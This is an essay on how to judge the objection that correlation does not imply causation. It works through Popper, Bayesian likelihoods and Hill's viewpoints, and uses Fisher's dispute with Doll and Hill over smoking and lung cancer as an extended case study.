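The claim that childhood poverty explains the illness can be tested without an experiment. If poverty is the whole explanation, then among people who grew up poor, those who handle the chemical should fall ill no more often than those who don't, and researchers could check this by asking people about their childhoods. The bare objection that some rival explanation might exist makes no such prediction. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the problem with the claim that unicorns exist. Failing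 to see one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Similarly, researchers who find that poverty, diet and smoking don't explain the illness have not shown that nothing else does.

It is reasonable to suggest a hidden cause if the suggestion leads to a prediction that can be checked. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was departing from the orbit Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. If they had said only that something unseen must be affecting Uranus, they would have been right, but nobody would have known where to look.

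Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, turns this into a rule that people may rescue a theory with an extra hypothesis only if the addition makes the theory easier to test. Without such a rule, people could rescue any theory. Popper quotes a scientist named Black, who had written more than a century earlier that a clever adjustment of conditions "will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". Popper also thought that scientists could disregard a bare appeal to derivations that someone might discover in the future. He was writing about defenders of old physical theories, but the point also applies to an objector who is sure that a common cause will be found one day.

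Popper didn't ask for conclusive disproof, which is impossible because people can always blame an awkward result on a bad experiment, as defenders of Newton did in the dispute with Einstein. He warned that anyone who insists on strict proof or strict disproof "will never benefit from experience". His rules instead govern how people treat their hypotheses. One rule is that people need a good reason to drop a hypothesis that has stood up to testing. A good reason might be that one of its consequences has proved false, or that a more testable hypothesis has replaced it.

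The bare objection is not a good reason in this sense. But Popper's rule protects only tested hypotheses. If researchers first noticed the correlation between the chemical and the illness and then proposed the causal claim to explain it, the claim has not yet passed any test.

### A rival that fits every result

One can also measure how much a correlation supports each explanation. Popper would have disliked this method, because he did not think evidence could make a theory even probable. But the method shows precisely what is wrong with a rival explanation that fits any result.

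The method uses the likelihood of each explanation, which is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. Suppose a study of the chemical could have found that exposed people fall ill more often than others, about as often, or less often. The explanations might give these three results the following probabilities.

| Result among the exposed | Chemical is the cause | Childhood poverty | Something else |
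|---|---|---|---|
| More illness | 80% | 80% | 33⅓% |
| About the same | 15% | 15% | 33⅓% |
| Less illness | 5% | 5% | 33⅓% |

The bare objection, "something else", would have fitted any of the three results equally well. But it can't give each of them a high probability, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose we start by giving the chemical a 20 per cent chance of being the explanation, poverty 20 per cent and "something else" 60 per cent. The study finds more illness among the exposed. We multiply each starting probability by the corresponding likelihood, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.20, and divide by their total of 0.52. The chemical and poverty each rise to 31 per cent, and "something else" falls to 38 per cent. The result doesn't help us choose between the chemical and poverty, because both predicted it equally well, but both gain at the expense of "something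 else", which predicted no particular result.

An objector might try to avoid this by waiting for the result and then describing a hidden cause of exactly the right strength to have made it certain. But a different result would have led the objector to describe a different hidden cause. Suppose the 60 per cent is split equally among three such causes, one for each possible result. When the result comes in, the matching cause keeps its 20 per cent and the other two drop to zero. The calculation again uses 0.16, 0.16 and 0.20, so tailoring the explanation to the result leaves the probability of something else at 38 per cent.

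Even so, 38 per cent is the highest of the three figures. The result did not raise the probability of the bare objection, but that probability started high and much of it remained. So the disagreement is about how high the starting probability should be.

In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, Gwern makes the best case for assigning a high probability to confounding. People tend to give about a one-third chance to each of three possibilities: A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. But "something else" covers many explanations. Suppose there are 40 different factors, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of producing a correlation like this one. The chance that at least one of them does is 55 per cent, even though any single factor the objector might name would sound far-fetched.

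Gwern suspects that the problem gets worse as the number of variables grows, because the number of correlated pairs grows faster than the number of causal ones. If one cause has 10 separate effects, the 11 variables make 55 correlated pairs, but one variable causes the other in only 10 of them. With 20 effects there are 210 correlated pairs and only 20 causal ones, so the causal share falls from 18 per cent to about 10. This doesn't happen in every network. If 11 variables form a chain in which each causes the next, all 55 pairs are causal, because each variable affects all the later ones. Gwern admits to having no proof that the problem generally gets worse. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher on causality whom Gwern consulted, agreed that there are many more ways for two variables to be correlated than for one to cause the other, but did not know of anyone who had worked out the exact numbers.

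If Gwern is right about a field, the objector can make a much better objection than the slogan, such as "most correlations in this field turn out not to be causal". A record of past correlations could show that claim to be false. The claim also applies equally to every correlation in the field, including the ones the objector likes.

### Evasive defenders and isolated demands

Someone defending a causal claim can be just as evasive as an objector. If later studies find no link between the chemical and the illness, the defender can say that the exposure was too brief or that the workers were unusually resistant. If people who handle the chemical are healthier than others, the defender can say that the harm is hidden because only healthy people take such jobs. Any of these explanations may be true, but if the defender has one for every possible result, the causal claim is as unfalsifiable as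 the objection that "something else" is responsible.

The Pennsylvania group avoided this when they suggested that frightened parents had under-reported their use of night lights. The suggestion would defend their finding, but someone could also check it. If it is right, answers parents gave before the publicity should still show the link.

A defender of a causal claim can also retreat from it when challenged. Michael Rutter, whom Gwern quotes, describes researchers who insist that they are studying only associations. A hidden common cause could not contradict them, because they no longer claim causation. Rutter calls this disingenuous, since it is hard to see why anyone would care about associations that had no bearing on causes.

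A related habit is the isolated demand for rigor, which Scott Alexander named in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he took is no longer the one they owned. But when he puts money in the bank, he expects the banker to return it to him as the same man who deposited it.

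In Alexander's scientific example, a "Science Czar" hears that a study has found benefits from a minimum wage and complains that the study is only correlational. The world's governments then split their countries in half and run a randomised trial for ten years. It finds the same benefits, but the Czar worries that other trials may have gone unpublished. Both complaints are reasonable. But when a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction, the Czar declares the debate over.

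Before accepting "correlation does not imply causation" from someone, one can therefore check whether they also raise it against a study of similar quality whose conclusion they like. Alexander does not fault people who do, such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom he describes as glaring at everything in the world for not being rigorous enough.

The test doesn't show whether an objection is correct, because people can make a correct objection that they would never apply to their own side. The Czar's double standard is a good reason to distrust the Czar, but the original minimum wage study was still only correlational, and its correlation might come from a hidden common cause.

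It can also be fair to apply different standards to different claims. Someone can consistently accept that car crashes cause head injuries but doubt that a particular food causes heart disease. Alternative explanations are much more probable for the food, because people who eat differently also differ in income, exercise and much else. It can also be sensible to require stronger evidence for an expensive decision than for a cheap one. An accusation of isolated rigour therefore requires two cases that are alike in these respects, and people who make the accusation often don't check that they are.

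### When nobody can answer the objector

The objector's best defence is that the question may be unanswerable because the evidence is inadequate. Suppose someone tosses a coin into a box, and the box is then lost at sea. Nobody can ever refute a person who says "you don't know that it landed heads", but that person is right, so being unfalsifiable is no fault in the remark. Gwern quotes the statistician John Tukey, who warned that "the data may not contain the answer", however badly people want one. The objection is useful if it points out that this is the case.

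On this view, the objector claims that the evidence can't separate the proposed cause from its rivals, and that claim can be false. In the chemical example, it is true of the original table, which poverty explains as well as the chemical does. It would no longer be true if researchers asked people about their childhoods, because the two explanations predict different rates of illness among those who grew up poor. An objector who keeps repeating the slogan after such a comparison, without saying what is wrong with the comparison, is no longer describing the evidence.

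It is therefore fair to ask an objector what observation, short of an experiment, would make the causal claim more believable. The statistician Irwin Bross went further and proposed rules that would require critics to name a rival explanation and show that it could account for the data. A rival also has to be strong enough to produce the whole correlation, which limits what it could be.

Some objectors will answer that no available observation would help, and occasionally they will be right. For example, when a governor claims to have cut unemployment, there may be no further records that would look different if a general recovery had cut it instead. Through no fault of the objector, a voter then has little to go on except how much governors usually affect unemployment.

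## Requiring a named rival explanation: the dispute over smoking and lung cancer

In July 1957 Ronald Fisher wrote to the British Medical Journal that researchers had not shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer, because alternative explanations "still await exclusion". He did not say what they were. Two weeks later another correspondent, Robert McCurdy, replied that the criticism "would not be so unfair" if Fisher had specified them. Fisher named two in the issue of 3 August. Others could then test both, though the more important test took decades.

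### The evidence against cigarettes

Fisher disputed the work of Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll. In 1948 and 1949 their team had interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals and 709 other patients matched for sex and age. In *Proof of Causality*, Doll (2002) gives the figures for the men, counting a gram of pipe or cigar tobacco as one cigarette.

| Cigarettes a day | Never smoked | 1–4 | 5–14 | 15–24 | 25 or more |
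|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 2 | 33 | 250 | 196 | 168 |
| Other patients | 27 | 55 | 293 | 190 | 84 |
| Relative risk | 1 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 27 |

The table can be used to compare lung cancer risk between smoking groups, but not to find what share of smokers get the disease, because the researchers chose how many patients of each kind to interview. Among the heaviest smokers, there were two lung cancer patients for each patient without it. Among men who had never smoked, there were 2 lung cancer patients and 27 without it, a ratio of 0.074. Dividing 2 by 0.074 gives 27, and for a rare disease this result is close to the relative risk. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. If there had been four, it would have been about half as large.

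Patients who suspect that smoking made them ill may remember their smoking differently, and interviewers may question cancer patients more closely. Doll and Hill could check for both problems because some patients who came in with suspected lung cancer turned out to have something else. The interviewers had believed these patients had lung cancer, yet the patients reported much the same smoking habits as the others without the disease.

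Another study did not depend on the memories of sick people. Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to about 60,000 British doctors, received about 40,000 replies, and then recorded who died and of what. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gives the yearly death rates from lung cancer as 0.07 per 1,000 for doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. The heaviest smokers therefore died of lung cancer at 32 times the non-smokers' rate.

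In 1950, Doll and Hill considered whether some common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, but said they couldn't think of one. Two years later, with more patients, they tested whether social class or living in a town could explain the link.

### Fisher names two rivals

Fisher had done more than anyone to establish random assignment as the basis of experiments, and he thought this evidence was the wrong kind. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, agreed that the first results had justified further research, but complained that the nineteen investigations reported since were "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". If a hidden common cause had produced the correlation in the first study, it could produce it in the later ones too. Fisher described an experiment that would have settled the question, but accepted that nobody could run it.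 It would forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke, compel another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day, and assign the teenagers to the two groups at random.

Fisher was provoked to write by an editorial in the British Medical Journal that called for warning the public by "all the modern devices of publicity". He thought it perfectly rational for a smoker to give up cigarettes as insurance against a danger the smoker couldn't assess, but he objected to frightening perhaps a hundred million smokers without knowing that they had anything to fear.

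Fisher named two explanations, one of which was reverse causation. Lung cancer develops slowly, and he supposed that a pre-cancerous lung would be slightly inflamed for years. People often reach for a cigarette when something irritates them, so the inflammation might make them smoke even if they felt no pain. He compared taking away their cigarettes to taking a white stick from a blind man.

Fisher suggested that this might go on for fifteen years before the cancer appeared. But most of Doll and Hill's patients had started smoking in their teens, some forty years before they fell ill. Fisher could have claimed instead that early cancer makes existing smokers smoke more. Men who had never smoked should then have been equally common in both groups, but there were 2 among the cancer patients and 27 among the other patients.

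Fisher preferred the other explanation, that a person's genotype, or genetic make-up, influences both smoking and lung cancer. Inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer. Fisher also thought that people choose whether to smoke cigarettes, a pipe or nothing partly "because they are made that way". If so, smokers and non-smokers would differ genetically, and we might expect their cancer rates to differ even if smoke were harmless.

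McCurdy had already considered and rejected this, because genes could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common. Fisher replied, in letters reprinted in his pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), that he had never claimed genes explained the increase, and saw no reason why it should have the same cause as the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers. This is logically correct, and Fisher did suggest other causes for the increase, including better diagnosis and the growth of towns. But he then needed at least two causes to explain what his opponents could explain with one.

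He also argued that smoking could not explain the increase. Lung cancer was rising faster among men than among women, although over fifty years many women had taken up smoking and men's habits had changed little. Doll replied that this ignored the long delay between smoking and cancer. A person's risk in the 1950s depended partly on how much they had smoked decades earlier, when far more men than women smoked. In 1976 Doll and Richard Peto compared death rates and smoking habits at the appropriate ages, and the discrepancy between men and women disappeared.

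Fisher's opponents also pointed out that heavy smokers got more lung cancer than light smokers, and that people who gave up got less than those who carried on. Fisher called these facts "only reiteration of the main association". This was a fair objection, because a genotype that increased both the craving for cigarettes and the risk of cancer would make the heaviest smokers the most likely to fall ill, and could make people who found it easy to stop the least likely. But the genotype would then have to correspond closely to how much people smoked, since even among doctors who smoked, those on 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at four times the rate of those on fewer than 15.

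### Fisher's evidence from twins

To find out whether genes influence smoking, Fisher compared identical twins, who have the same genes, with non-identical twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. He obtained records of male twins in Germany from Otmar von Verschuer and of mostly female twins in London from Eliot Slater.

| | Pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits |
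|---|---|---|
| Identical, Germany | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| Non-identical, Germany | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Identical, London | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Non-identical, London | 18 | 9 (50%) |

(A reprint that circulates online gives the totals of identical pairs as 31 and 33, but its own categories add up to 51 and 53.)

A New Scientist writer using the name Geminus offered a rival explanation of these figures, suggesting that identical twins may copy each other's habits because everyone treats them as a unit. Fisher replied that such assumptions "should, for scientific purposes, be supported by verifiable observations", and supplied some from Slater's identical twins. Of the 27 pairs separated at birth or shortly after, 4 (15 per cent) had different smoking habits, compared with 5 (19 per cent) of the 26 pairs who grew up together. If copying had made the twins alike, the separated pairs should have differed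 more often.

This was a good answer to a specific objection. Fisher was also asking of Geminus roughly what McCurdy had asked of Fisher, and by that standard Fisher's own hypothesis was only half supported. The twin records were evidence that genes influence smoking. For the genotype to explain the correlation, the same genes would also need to have a strong effect on lung cancer that did not involve smoke. Fisher had no data on that, and wrote only that genetically different groups "would be expected to differ in cancer incidence".

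### The puzzle about inhaling

Fisher's best argument against cigarettes as the cause came from Doll and Hill's own interviews. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, smokers who inhale should get lung cancer more often than those who don't. But 62 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67 per cent of the smokers without it.

Doll and Hill had found a smaller proportion of inhalers among the cancer patients than among the patients without cancer. Fisher saw that this was more surprising than it looked, because heavy smokers were more likely to inhale. Suppose that 60 per cent of light smokers and 80 per cent of heavy smokers inhale, and that inhaling has no effect on cancer. If heavy smokers make up half of the patients without cancer and three-quarters of the cancer patients, then 70 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second will inhale. So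 we would expect a larger proportion of inhalers among the cancer patients even if inhaling did nothing.

Fisher eventually obtained the original counts and compared inhalers with non-inhalers who smoked similar amounts. The inhalers had about 10 per cent fewer cancers than they would have had at the non-inhalers' rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. He asked why the Medical Research Council, which had employed Doll and Hill, did not tell the public that inhaling prevents lung cancer. He was arguing that anyone who inferred a cause from the correlation with cigarettes had to accept the same inference about inhaling, though he didn't believe it himself.

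Doll replied that nobody knew where in the lungs the smoke droplets settled, so nobody could predict what inhaling would do. An expert had warned Doll and Hill about this problem in 1949, before they published, so it was not an excuse invented later to save the theory. In 1952, with more patients, they found that inhalers had a lower risk of cancer in the large airways and a higher risk in the outer parts of the lung. This could be because deep breaths carry smoke past the large airways. Fisher never addressed the 1952 figures, though they were five years old when he wrote his first letter.

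But Fisher was right that researchers should have pursued the question of inhaling further. The questionnaire sent to doctors didn't ask about it, though doctors would have known what the word meant. Fisher suspected that the subject had become "distasteful" to the research workers. The inhaling puzzle counted against the simplest theory of how smoke causes cancer, but it gave little support to the genotype explanation, which would have fitted just as well if the cancer patients had inhaled more.

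### What happened to twins who differed

Fisher's hypothesis makes a clear prediction about pairs of identical twins in which only one smokes. If genes explain the whole correlation, the twin who smokes should get lung cancer no more often than the other.

The first studies of twin pairs in which only one twin smoked found only small differences in mortality, so for a time it was still reasonable to believe the genotype explanation. Kaprio and Koskenvuo (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease*, used a 1975 questionnaire to find 2,488 such same-sex pairs in Finland. Among the identical pairs, the smokers had higher mortality than their twins, both overall and in the analyses of lung cancer and heart disease. A 21-year study of Swedish twins also found higher mortality among the smokers.

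Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, combined twin registers from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. They had smoking records for 115,407 twins and followed them for a median of 28.5 years. In 3,274 identical pairs, one twin had smoked and the other never had. One twin developed lung cancer in 40 of these pairs, and both twins did in none. If genotype were the whole explanation, the 40 cases should have split about evenly between smokers and non-smokers, but 35 were smokers and 5 were not.

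The researchers calculated a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups develop a disease over time. The smokers' rate was 5.4 times that of their identical twins, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0. Among non-identical pairs it was 5.0 times, with an interval from 3.2 to 7.9. If genes were producing much of the correlation, it should have been weaker among the identical twins, who are better matched, but there was no sign of that.

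The intervals are wide enough that genes could have played some part. In the whole sample, 5.7 per cent of current smokers and 0.6 per cent of people who had never smoked would get lung cancer by the age of 80, a ratio of about 9.5. Between identical twins, the ratio for current smokers was 6.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 17.3. The drop from 9.5 to 6.0 might be due to shared genes, a shared upbringing or chance.

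Comparing twins does not remove every hidden common cause. The twin who smoked may also have been more likely to work with asbestos, for example. But someone who says that the genotype is the only hidden common cause can't make that objection. In *Some Counterclaims Undermine Themselves in Observational Studies*, Rosenbaum points out that supposing a rival claim to be true may justify an otherwise unjustified analysis, which may then support the original claim more strongly. If Fisher's is the only rival explanation, identical twins are a fair comparison, and smoking accounts for the whole fivefold difference.

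Doll also rejects the genotype explanation because of what happened to whole populations when some groups gave up smoking. Quitters might differ genetically from people who carry on, but a population's genes hardly change when many of its smokers stop. If smoke were harmless, the population's overall rate of lung cancer should not change either. The study Doll published with Peto in 1976 found that the rate did change.

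Fisher proposed the genotype as a rival explanation in 1957 and died in 1962, so he saw none of these results. The twin test needed a great many people because only about one in eighty of the relevant Nordic pairs had a case of lung cancer, even after decades. Fisher's German data included 12 identical pairs with distinctly different smoking habits, and at that rate there would probably not have been a single case among them. A named rival can be testable in principle long before anyone has the data to test it, and smokers in 1957 had to decide without that data.

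### What Fisher got right

Fisher was right that genes influence smoking and lung cancer. Hjelmborg and colleagues estimate that, among twin pairs in which both had smoked, genetic differences account for 37 per cent of the variation in susceptibility to lung cancer, with a confidence interval of 25 to 49 per cent.

Geneticists have found a common cause of the kind he proposed. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) reports that variants on chromosome 15 affect both how people smoke and, directly, their risk of lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies of the risky variant instead of none multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7. In an American study that began in 1959 and matched nearly 37,000 heavy smokers to similar non-smokers, the smokers' death rate from lung cancer was about nine times as high. By an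 argument that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made in 1959, a common cause would have to be far stronger than this variant to explain such a difference.

People who have the best-known variant in this region smoke more and find it harder to stop. But Hjelmborg and colleagues cite an analysis of 14,900 people with lung cancer and 29,485 without, in which the variant did not raise the risk of lung cancer for non-smokers. If it causes cancer only in people who smoke, it can't be an alternative explanation to smoking. Variants elsewhere do raise the risk for non-smokers, so a small part of Fisher's idea survives.

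His doubts were also less eccentric at the time than they seem now. *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004), a history of the debate, finds that a substantial number of senior statisticians and epidemiologists had concerns about the evidence. They agreed that the field needed explicit standards for judging causes but disagreed about what those standards should be. According to Fisher, Hill himself was at first unwilling to claim he had proved causation, and said only that he didn't see what else it could be.

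Fisher's error was to hold on to the doubt as other evidence accumulated. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, accuses him of "the fallacy of the possible proof", in which someone believes an explanation is probable because it is possible, particularly if they thought of it themselves. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who wrote the Royal Society's memoir of Fisher, offered a kinder explanation. In a passage Doll quotes, they say Fisher was at his best with small, self-contained sets of data and had never been much interested in assembling large amounts from varied sources. The case against cigarettes depended on combining data in that way.

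Fisher was himself a smoker and, in the late 1950s, a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee. Bennett (1991), in *R. A. Fisher and the Role of a Statistical Consultant*, defends him against the suggestion that he misrepresented data for the industry, and argues from his letters that he was deeply concerned about misleading consumers with a doubtful statistical result. The historian Robert Proctor, a severe critic of the tobacco companies, suspects that Fisher was naive and contrasts him with the companies' executives, who had plenty of evidence that smoking caused cancer, as Gelman (2022) reports in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*

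Fisher's smoking and his consultancy are good reasons to check his arguments carefully. But they couldn't show whether the genotype was responsible, and once he had named it, people could investigate it without settling his motives. According to Walter Bodmer, a former student who visited him shortly before he died, Fisher had come to accept that smoking was a "co-factor" in lung cancer and meant to announce it. The story reached print through Doll, his old opponent, and Fisher left no public statement to confirm it.

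### The armchair critic

In the 1965 lecture, Hill considered critics who, unlike Fisher, named no rival explanation. He argued that if something else in smokers' lives explained so large an excess of lung cancer, it would have to be closely tied both to smoking and to the amount people smoked, and so "should be easily detectable". If researchers couldn't detect it or reasonably infer what it was, Hill thought they could reject "the vague contention of the armchair critic" that it might exist.

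Hill's argument depends on the size of the correlation, although people sometimes quote it as a general licence to ignore the bare objection. He contrasted lung cancer with coronary thrombosis, which killed smokers at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. He thought it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise was the real cause of that difference, though he believed there was good evidence that smoking was a cause there too. An armchair critic may therefore deserve a hearing when the difference is twofold but not when it is thirtyfold.

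The argument also doesn't rule out Fisher's genetic explanation. Hill was writing about explanations in "environmental terms", such as diet or occupation, which an interviewer could ask about. Nobody in 1965 could read a smoker's genes, so the failure to detect a responsible gene was weak evidence that there wasn't one. Doll's weaker version of the rule avoids this problem. He writes that researchers need to explore confounding, but that it "should not be postulated without some idea of what it might be". Fisher had such an idea, and Doll called it by far the most important of Fisher's criticisms.

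### Bross's rules for critics

Irwin Bross set out his rules for critics in a 1960 article in the journal Cancer. Under them, a critic who proposed a genotype as the explanation would also have to show that it was tenable.

Bross described four kinds of bad criticism. A hit-and-run critic points out a flaw without asking whether it affects the conclusion. A dogmatic critic applies a fixed rule, for example that only a randomised trial can show a cause. A speculative critic proposes a rival explanation without checking it against the data, and a critic with tunnel vision considers only the evidence that suits them. Fisher's first letter comes close to hit-and-run criticism because it leaves its alternatives unnamed, and his silence about the 1952 figures on inhaling looks like tunnel vision.

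Gelman, in *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism*, finds Bross's advice reasonable but thinks nearly all criticism has some value, including criticism that doesn't follow it. Even narrow-minded comments have led him to real and fixable mistakes in his own papers. He also notes that scientists assign the burden of proof inconsistently. Before a paper is published, a referee may mention a possible flaw without showing that it matters, and the author has to fix it or explain why it is unimportant. After publication, the critic has to show that the flaw matters. It is hard to see why publication should change who has to investigate the flaw, since the flaw itself is the same.

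Critics may also be unable to meet Bross's standard because they don't have the data. An employer's critics may suspect that its pay records hide discrimination, and its defenders may suspect that they exaggerate it, but only the employer may have the files that would show who is right. Fisher had the same problem with inhaling, because he could not compare men who smoked similar amounts until he had the counts from Doll and Hill, which he said had taken some years to get. Under a strict version of Bross's rule, researchers could protect a weak finding by withholding their records.

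The word "tenable" is unclear. In 1958 Fisher had good evidence that genes influence smoking, but none that the same genes cause lung cancer in people who don't smoke. A lenient judge might call his genetic explanation tenable, while a strict one would ask for evidence of the link to cancer and an estimate of its strength. A stricter standard requires statisticians to learn more about genetics and lung disease before making any criticism, so fewer people will be able to make one.

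Bross's rule makes two demands of a critic, and the second can take far more work. The first is to name a rival explanation and work out what it predicts, which requires no data and which Fisher more or less did within two weeks. The second is to show that the rival is strong enough, or that its predictions hold, which may take a laboratory or a national register of twins. It seems fair to require the first from anyone who wants a reply and leave the second to whoever has the means. A person making a decision can then look into a named rival but give it little weight until there is some evidence for it.

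### When an objection is specific enough

We can check whether an objector has properly named a rival explanation by asking them to complete this sentence: "If this is the whole explanation, the correlation should disappear among ..." The objections so far would give these completions.

| Objection | The correlation should disappear among ... |
|---|---|
| A genotype causes both smoking and lung cancer | identical twins of whom only one smokes |
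| Early lung cancer makes people start smoking | people who started long before the cancer could have begun |
| Short-sighted parents leave a light on | children whose parents both see well |
| Women with both implants and the disease are likelier to reply | all the women who received the questionnaire |
| Correlation does not imply causation | (no answer) |

The objector has to complete the sentence before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose whichever group happened to show no correlation. The group must also be one that somebody could find, which rules out "people who are alike in every way that matters."

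Many rival explanations account for only part of a correlation. An objector who suspects one of these can predict that the correlation will shrink rather than disappear, but should say roughly by how much. If genes accounted for half of the extra lung cancer among smokers, a ninefold risk in the general population would fall to about fivefold between identical twins of whom only one smokes. A prediction that the risk will fall by some unspecified amount is much harder to refute, because almost any study will find a slightly different figure from the last one.

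Fisher's genotype explanation passes this test even though it turned out to be wrong, because the test is only whether people can check the objection. If the researchers who made the causal claim hold the necessary records, the objector need only say which ones to check, and it is then up to the researchers to answer.

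## Testing a rival explanation with observations alone

If someone who objects to a causal claim can say where the correlation should disappear, observations can test that prediction. Researchers can look at cases where the causal claim predicts something different about the same people, as they did with pairs of twins in which only one smoked.

Hill described a case in which a rival explanation was fairly easy to test. About a thousand men worked at, or had retired from, a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. A sceptic might have said that men who took such jobs were poor and already in bad health. If that explained the deaths, we would expect to find different facts elsewhere than if work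 at the refinery caused the cancers.

| Fact to check | If refining is the cause | If the men were unhealthy anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from other cancers | Normal | Above normal | 11, with 10 to 11 expected |
| Deaths from all other causes | Normal | Above normal | 67, with 72 expected |
| Jobs of the men with extra cancers | Particular jobs | All jobs | Chemical processes only |
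| Men hired after changes to the refinery in 1923 | Perhaps no extra cancers | Extra cancers | No extra cancers |

The last result would have meant little in 1938, because these cancers can take decades to appear. But Doll followed the workforce until 1956, and by then some of the later recruits had had more than thirty years to develop cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible or studied a similar refinery, yet Hill saw no difficulty in reaching a conclusion.

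Like objectors, researchers should write down their predictions before seeing the results. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (Small, 2024) describes a cautionary example, a study of hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. The researchers had registered a plan to test patients for the virus on days 1, 4, 7 and 14, but their paper reported days 3 to 6 and made day 6 the main result. Day 4 was the only planned day that appeared in the paper, and it provided the weakest evidence of the four reported days. Researchers who can't assign treatments can still commit to an outcome and an analysis in advance. The statistician Donald Rubin goes further and recommends that they choose their comparison groups without access to any outcome data.

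### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's 1965 lecture lists nine aspects of a correlation to consider before deciding that it is causal. Each can count against some rival explanations but not others. The table draws partly on Lucas and McMichael's reassessment, *Association or causation*.

| Viewpoint | What it can count against | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: the relative risk is large | Chance and weak common causes | A real cause has a small effect, or a common cause is strong |
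| Consistency: different studies agree | Chance and errors peculiar to one study | All the studies share a flaw |
| Specificity: the link is limited to certain people or diseases | Common causes that affect health in general | One cause has many effects |
| Temporality: the exposure came first | Reverse causation | The disease began long before anyone diagnosed it |
| Biological gradient: more exposure, more disease | Chance and rivals unrelated to the dose | A common cause rises with the dose |
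| Plausibility: a mechanism is known | Coincidence | Biologists have yet to discover the mechanism |
| Coherence: the claim fits other known facts | Rivals that conflict with those facts | The rival fits them too |
| Experiment: disease falls after people reduce the exposure | Common causes that the change left alone | Something else changed at the same time |
| Analogy: a similar exposure has a similar effect | Coincidence | The similarity is superficial |

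Strength of association is first on Hill's list, and he measured it by ratios. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with polluted water and 5 per 10,000 supplied with cleaner water. The first rate is about 14 times the second, although the difference is less than one death per hundred houses. Hill thought the ratio was the better guide to whether the water was responsible, while the difference better showed how many lives were at stake.

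Agreement between studies is weak evidence if they all make the same mistake. Hill describes a study that compared ulcer patients with hernia patients by asking both about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. The hernia patients would therefore report fewer crises even if crises had no effect on ulcers, and repeating the study would give the same false result. Hill gives more weight to agreement between different methods. Twenty-nine studies that looked back at patients' smoking and seven that followed smokers over time had linked cigarettes with lung cancer by 1964. Faulty memories could not have produced the correlation in the seven, although the genotype Fisher proposed could have.

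The gradient is more likely to mislead, because it may only repeat the original correlation. Fisher made this complaint about the higher cancer rates of heavy smokers, and Lucas and McMichael make the same point about any common cause that comes in degrees. Suppose a chemical is harmless, but 60 per cent of people who grew up poor fall ill, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If 10 per cent of the people who never handle the chemical grew up poor, 50 per cent of those who handle it occasionally and 90 per cent of those who handle it daily, then 24, 40 and 56 per cent of the three groups will fall ill. Illness rises steadily with exposure, although the chemical causes none of it. Conversely, some real causes have no simple gradient, because they do harm only above a threshold.

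Hill was convinced that we cannot require a causal explanation to be plausible. A nineteenth-century prize essayist thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on the vermin aboard, but we now know that lice carry it. By contrast, the nursery lamp had a plausible mechanism, but later studies could not find the correlation.

According to Hill, none of the nine provides indisputable evidence, and "none can be required as a *sine qua non*". Lucas and McMichael make an exception for temporality, because a cause can't come after its effect. With a slow disease such as lung cancer, though, it can be hard to tell which came first.

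Counting how many viewpoints a correlation satisfies would therefore be a mistake. Fisher's genotype would have produced a strong, consistent and graded correlation in which the smoking came first, so finding these four features in the data was little evidence against his explanation. Hill wanted people to use the list to ask whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect.

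### Outcomes that the exposure cannot affect

A negative control is a more deliberate test based on specificity. Researchers choose an outcome that the exposure can't affect but the suspected common cause would. If the exposure is correlated with that outcome too, the common cause probably contributes to the original correlation.

People who wear cycle helmets, an example Lucas and McMichael mention, may have fewer head injuries because helmets work or because cautious people buy them. Caution should also reduce leg injuries, which a helmet can't prevent. Suppose helmet wearers' rate of head injury is 40 per cent of other cyclists' and their rate of leg injury is 80 per cent. If caution reduces both kinds of injury by the same proportion, it accounts for a fall in head injuries to 80 per cent. The helmet accounts for the further fall from 80 to 40 per cent, so it halves the risk of head injury.

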